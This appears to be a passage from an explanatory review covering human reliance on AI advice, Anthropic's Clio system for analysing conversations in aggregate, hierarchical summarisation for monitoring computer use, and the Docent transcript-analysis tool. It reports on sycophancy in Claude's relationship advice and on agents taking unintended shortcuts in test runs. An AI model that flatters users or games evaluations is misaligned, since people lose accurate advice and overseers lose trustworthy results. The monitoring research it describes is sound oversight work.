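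In *EvalTree* (2025), a language model first names the skill that each question tests. The method then clusters the questions by skill into a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones, and measures accuracy at every branch. Because the clustering starts from named skills, each group is based on something people can put into words.

Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions may explain why the lessons on MMLU failed. An earlier test by Mozannar and colleagues casts some doubt on this. They planted known groups in their data and measured how well IntegrAI recovered them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random grouping scores about 0. IntegrAI scored 0.17 on MMLU and only 0.02 on the traffic-light photos, yet teaching helped only on the photos. The planted groups may not resemble the real ones, but poor recovery doesn't seem to fully explain the failure.

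### Predicting errors instead of correcting them

The measure of success may also be flawed. Team accuracy, the share of questions a person answers correctly with the AI's help, depends on two abilities. The person has to recognise that the AI is likely to be wrong and then find a better answer. Stringham and colleagues propose measuring only whether people can predict the AI's errors.

They recruited 20 people, all doctoral students in language processing or their friends. In an earlier pilot, most crowdworkers had misunderstood the task or given nonsensical reasons. For each of 20 MMLU questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' study and judged the same questions again.

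Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants (p = 0.0009), with an effect size of 0.88 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. The same descriptions had failed to raise team accuracy, so Stringham and colleagues conclude that whether teaching looks successful can depend on the measure used.

The evidence has two weaknesses that the p-value doesn't reflect. No control group judged the questions twice without the lesson, so some of the gain could come from practice. According to the appendix, the researchers also graded people on whether they chose the option that the lessons called for, so a high score may show that someone remembered the lesson rather than that they could predict GPT-3.5's actual mistakes.

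Another problem is that most of the gain may come from people learning when to choose "uncertain". The researchers added five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, so "uncertain" was the right answer. Scores on these rose from 0% to 63%. If they made up a quarter of each person's 20 questions, this rise alone would add about 16 points to the average score. The total gain was 11 points for people with graduate training in computer science and 20 for the others.

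The results by subject show that descriptions can be hard to apply. Scores rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, both of which the descriptions mentioned. On moral scenarios, which the descriptions didn't mention, scores fell from 64% to 12%. One description said the AI does well on sociology, and participants probably thought this applied to moral scenarios too. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants wrote their own descriptions of an AI's weak areas. Only half of the participants got them right, and they performed significantly better than the rest.

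### The cost of rejecting a whole cluster

A person who recognises every question in a cluster still has to decide what to do about it. In an invented example, a model gets 15% of 1,000 questions wrong overall, but 40% of the 200 questions in one cluster.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Outside it | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| All questions | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

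The cluster easily passes the threshold, with an error ratio of 80/120, or 0.67, and it covers 53% of the errors. A user who rejects every answer in it avoids 80 wrong answers but also rejects 120 right ones.

Rejecting the model's answers helps only if the replacements are right more often. Users who answer the 200 questions themselves must get more than 60% right to do better than the model. The people in Mozannar and colleagues' study got 52.8% of MMLU questions right without help. At that rate, they would get about 106 of the 200 right, 14 fewer than the model. Someone who got 80% right would get 40 more than the model. This could explain why team accuracy on MMLU stayed flat, and Mozannar and colleagues also point to the wide gap between human and AI performance on that test. They add that GPT-3.5 often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, which warned users even without a lesson.

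Checking the answers is usually better than rejecting them. Reliable checks find one error per 2.5 answers checked in the cluster, compared with one per 6.7 across all the questions. When nobody can check an answer or supply another, rejecting the cluster makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as losing a right one, because 1.5 is the ratio of right to wrong answers in the cluster (120/80). In medicine, where a wrong answer can be very harmful, rejection might be justified for a cluster with a much smaller share of wrong answers.

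### Warnings that people can't use

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), 225 participants classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds, some with help from a simulated AI. The AI was 95% accurate on most items but 40% and 20% accurate on two small groups. In one version of the experiment, participants saw a correct warning on every item in those groups, so they didn't have to find the pattern or recognise when it applied.

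The warnings helped with one pair of woodpecker species, where people who saw the AI's answer without a warning did worse than people with no AI. The warnings made no significant difference on the flagged reviews, which participants had to label genuine or fake. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI. But since there were only two labels, choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time in the weaker group.

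Across all items, people who had the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people with no AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. Much of that gain came from people following the AI more often on items without a warning. Describing where a model fails can therefore also help by showing people where it is safe to trust the model.

A fair test has to count both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson measured both in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment in which 400 people answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. The researchers tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the final answer. These interventions tended to reduce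 over-reliance, but often made people rely less on correct advice too. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between the two, and only on the reasoning questions.

General warnings don't always have even that effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students advice that contradicted their diagnoses. The students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses when the advice carried a warning and 15.3% when it didn't. They took little of the advice even without a warning, so a warning could not have lowered that rate by much.

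Under-reliance on a model can be a larger problem than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, people missed 3.9% of the chances to benefit from correct advice. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. A lesson that leads such users to reject whole groups of answers could easily do more harm than good.

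## Clio and hierarchical summaries: reviewing many conversations together

The error patterns in those lessons came from test questions with known answers. A company that runs a chatbot has no answer key for its users' conversations, which are often private and too numerous for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built for this situation. Language models read the conversations and give analysts only the patterns.

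### How Clio groups conversations

1. **Extract.** Clio records several attributes of each conversation. Ordinary code counts the messages, and a small, cheap model answers questions such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without names or other identifying details.
2. **Cluster.** Clio turns each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar meanings. The number of clusters depends on the size of the sample and can reach many thousands.
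3. **Name.** A stronger model reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.
4. **Arrange.** The model sorts clusters into broader categories, level by level. With L levels, each has (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)) times as many clusters as the one below. For 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, that is a tenth.
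5. **Filter.** Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model removes any description that contains private information.

In one public chat, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put the chat in a cluster about developing language models, then in a broader one about machine learning, and finally in the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That category also included a philosophical question about what is real. Category names at that level can be too vague for an analyst to act on.

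Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices. Reading them one at a time accounts for $45 of that, so finding patterns across them costs less than $4. The estimate doesn't include the time people spend checking the results.

### Recovering known topics

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio formed its own clusters and then assigned each one to a topic. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. It placed 84% correctly on a similar set covering 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's tendency to avoid harmful material lowered that score, partly by making the test conversations worse.

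This test was easier than real use because the researchers gave Clio the list of correct topics for the last step. When Clio created its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

People who checked Clio's output on real conversations also judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. The summaries' main fault was leaving out some requests in long conversations on several topics.

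### Harm that no single conversation shows

In real traffic, Clio found a cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many different accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them.

This example is a stronger case for reviewing conversations together than the vaccination questions in joint answer review, where a careful reader could have caught the error from one answer. Even a perfect review of one conversation would have found nothing wrong here, because the abuse consisted of coordination between accounts.

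Anthropic describes a similar pattern in attempts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. A single request to act as an expert data analyst seems harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious.

Both examples are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so they don't show how often such searches fail or raise false alarms. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on simulated traffic. They found that monitoring across accounts caught misuse about 30% earlier than judging one context at a time, though the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

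Clusters can also expose mistakes in the tools that judge conversations individually. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that flag likely violations of its rules. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

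The disagreements were more informative. The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with job applications, perhaps because these contain so much personal information. They also wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A cluster of such mistakes points to a cause that a developer could fix, even though any one of them would look like a stray error. The comparison also revealed kinds of harmful conversation that the classifiers often missed. However, it treats Claude's ratings as correct, and their correlation with human ratings was 0.84 in a check of 200 conversations.

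### Summarising the summaries

Clio looks for patterns across many users, but harm can also build up within one account. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer. A request to click a button on a web page might come from someone testing the page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such cases.

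1. **Summarise each interaction.** A model condenses the request and Claude's response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. It records the user's apparent intent and any effects in the real world.
2. **Summarise the summaries.** A model reads hundreds of these together, usually from one account, and writes a report on how the account uses Claude. The report includes a level of harm and cites representative interactions.
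3. **Check.** A person reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the person also reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

An account with 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each would have 30 million tokens in total, far too many for one prompt, but summaries of 300 tokens each would take up only 90,000. One summary of Claude opening a page and clicking a banner is consistent with a website test, but 300 like it, involving advertisements for dozens of unrelated companies, would suggest a click farm.

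Anthropic staff rated 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough for judging harm, and 98% complete enough. At 96%, about 12 of the 300 summaries would be too inaccurate to rely on. The clicking would still be obvious because it recurs, but an account's only harmful action could be in one of those 12. The second round of condensing could also drop that action, as happens with rare lessons in a playbook.

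The account reports are harder to evaluate. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no figures. The researchers compared the reports' harm ratings with reviewers' judgements, but the reviewers opened the original interactions only if the report looked suspicious. A report that left out the harm could therefore have been counted as correct.

The method can flag harms that nobody listed in advance, because the model is prompted to report anything overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which weren't on the list of harms. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was some advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company also uses the method to monitor for harmful cyber activity.

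### From a pattern to new training data

Staff investigated most of the documented findings and, where they confirmed a violation, issued a warning or a ban. After the release of computer use, staff also used Clio's results to refine their safety measures, though Tamkin and colleagues don't say how. They suggest that the classifier errors could guide improvements but don't report a corrected classifier.

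A clearer example of feedback to the model concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an analysis of a million conversations, including about 38,000 requests for personal advice. A classifier judged each advice conversation separately and found sycophancy in 9%. When Anthropic sorted the results by topic, the rate for relationships was 25%. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

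Anthropic then looked for conditions that made sycophancy more likely. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's advice and 9% when they didn't. Users also pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations versus an average of 15% for other topics. Anthropic created synthetic training conversations based on the ways people pushed back, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles.

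The published figures for pushback explain very little of the difference between topics. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, the sycophancy rate for relationships would be about 10.9% (0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9), compared with 10.4% if the amount of pushback were average. The actual rate was 25%, so either pushback has a much stronger effect in these conversations or something else matters more, such as hearing only one side of a dispute.

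Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained with the new data, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the data contributed. The test also used conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which would have put Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage if it was one of those models.

### What clusters invent and what they hide

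In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot that let outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation but saw only the resulting categories. If a badly worded question produced a false pattern, they couldn't read the conversations to catch it.

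The teams first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company withheld all results from one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording had caused misleading descriptions.

The appendix also warns that Claude will invent a pattern if a question requires one. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude finds a fault even where there was none, so they should allow the answer "nothing notable". Cluster names can also be exaggerated, partly because the prompts favour clear descriptions of harm. For example, a correct answer without hedging may end up in a cluster about "overconfidence".

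Cluster size is also an unreliable measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends measuring frequency with fixed categories and using clusters to see what each category contains. It also warns that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

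Rare events are even harder to find. If Claude recommended a dangerous drug dose in one conversation out of 100,000, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three cases on average. Clio would probably drop them for privacy or merge them into a larger cluster about medicine. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. But Tamkin and colleagues say that even then Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Checking each conversation separately is better suited to that.

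The minimum sizes are one of several layers of privacy protection. In Tamkin and colleagues' tests, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

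In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio, so these layers do not guarantee privacy. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum sizes substantially for future studies, which should protect users better but will also hide more small patterns.

### Docent: patterns with the evidence attached

Developers usually face fewer privacy restrictions with an agent's test runs, so they can check a pattern against the original records. The research lab Transluce makes a tool for this called Docent. A model reads each run separately and answers a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Docent then groups the answers by root cause.

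Docent can also compare successes with failures. Transluce used it to investigate why the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the earlier GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. The procedure selects tasks on which the newer model does worse and compares one of its failed runs with the older model's successful ones. It also checks whether avoiding the failure made a difference to the successful runs, which helps rule out explanations that fit the failed run but had nothing to do with the result.

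Docent's reports cite every run behind each claim, according to Transluce, so a developer can open those runs and look for a better explanation, though this still takes time. The US standards agency NIST describes AI tools for reviewing transcripts as "relatively nascent" and expects evaluators to keep reading some transcripts themselves, using the tools to help choose which ones. NIST found that an AI reviewer spotted unintended shortcuts more reliably when it also had information about each task's intended solution.
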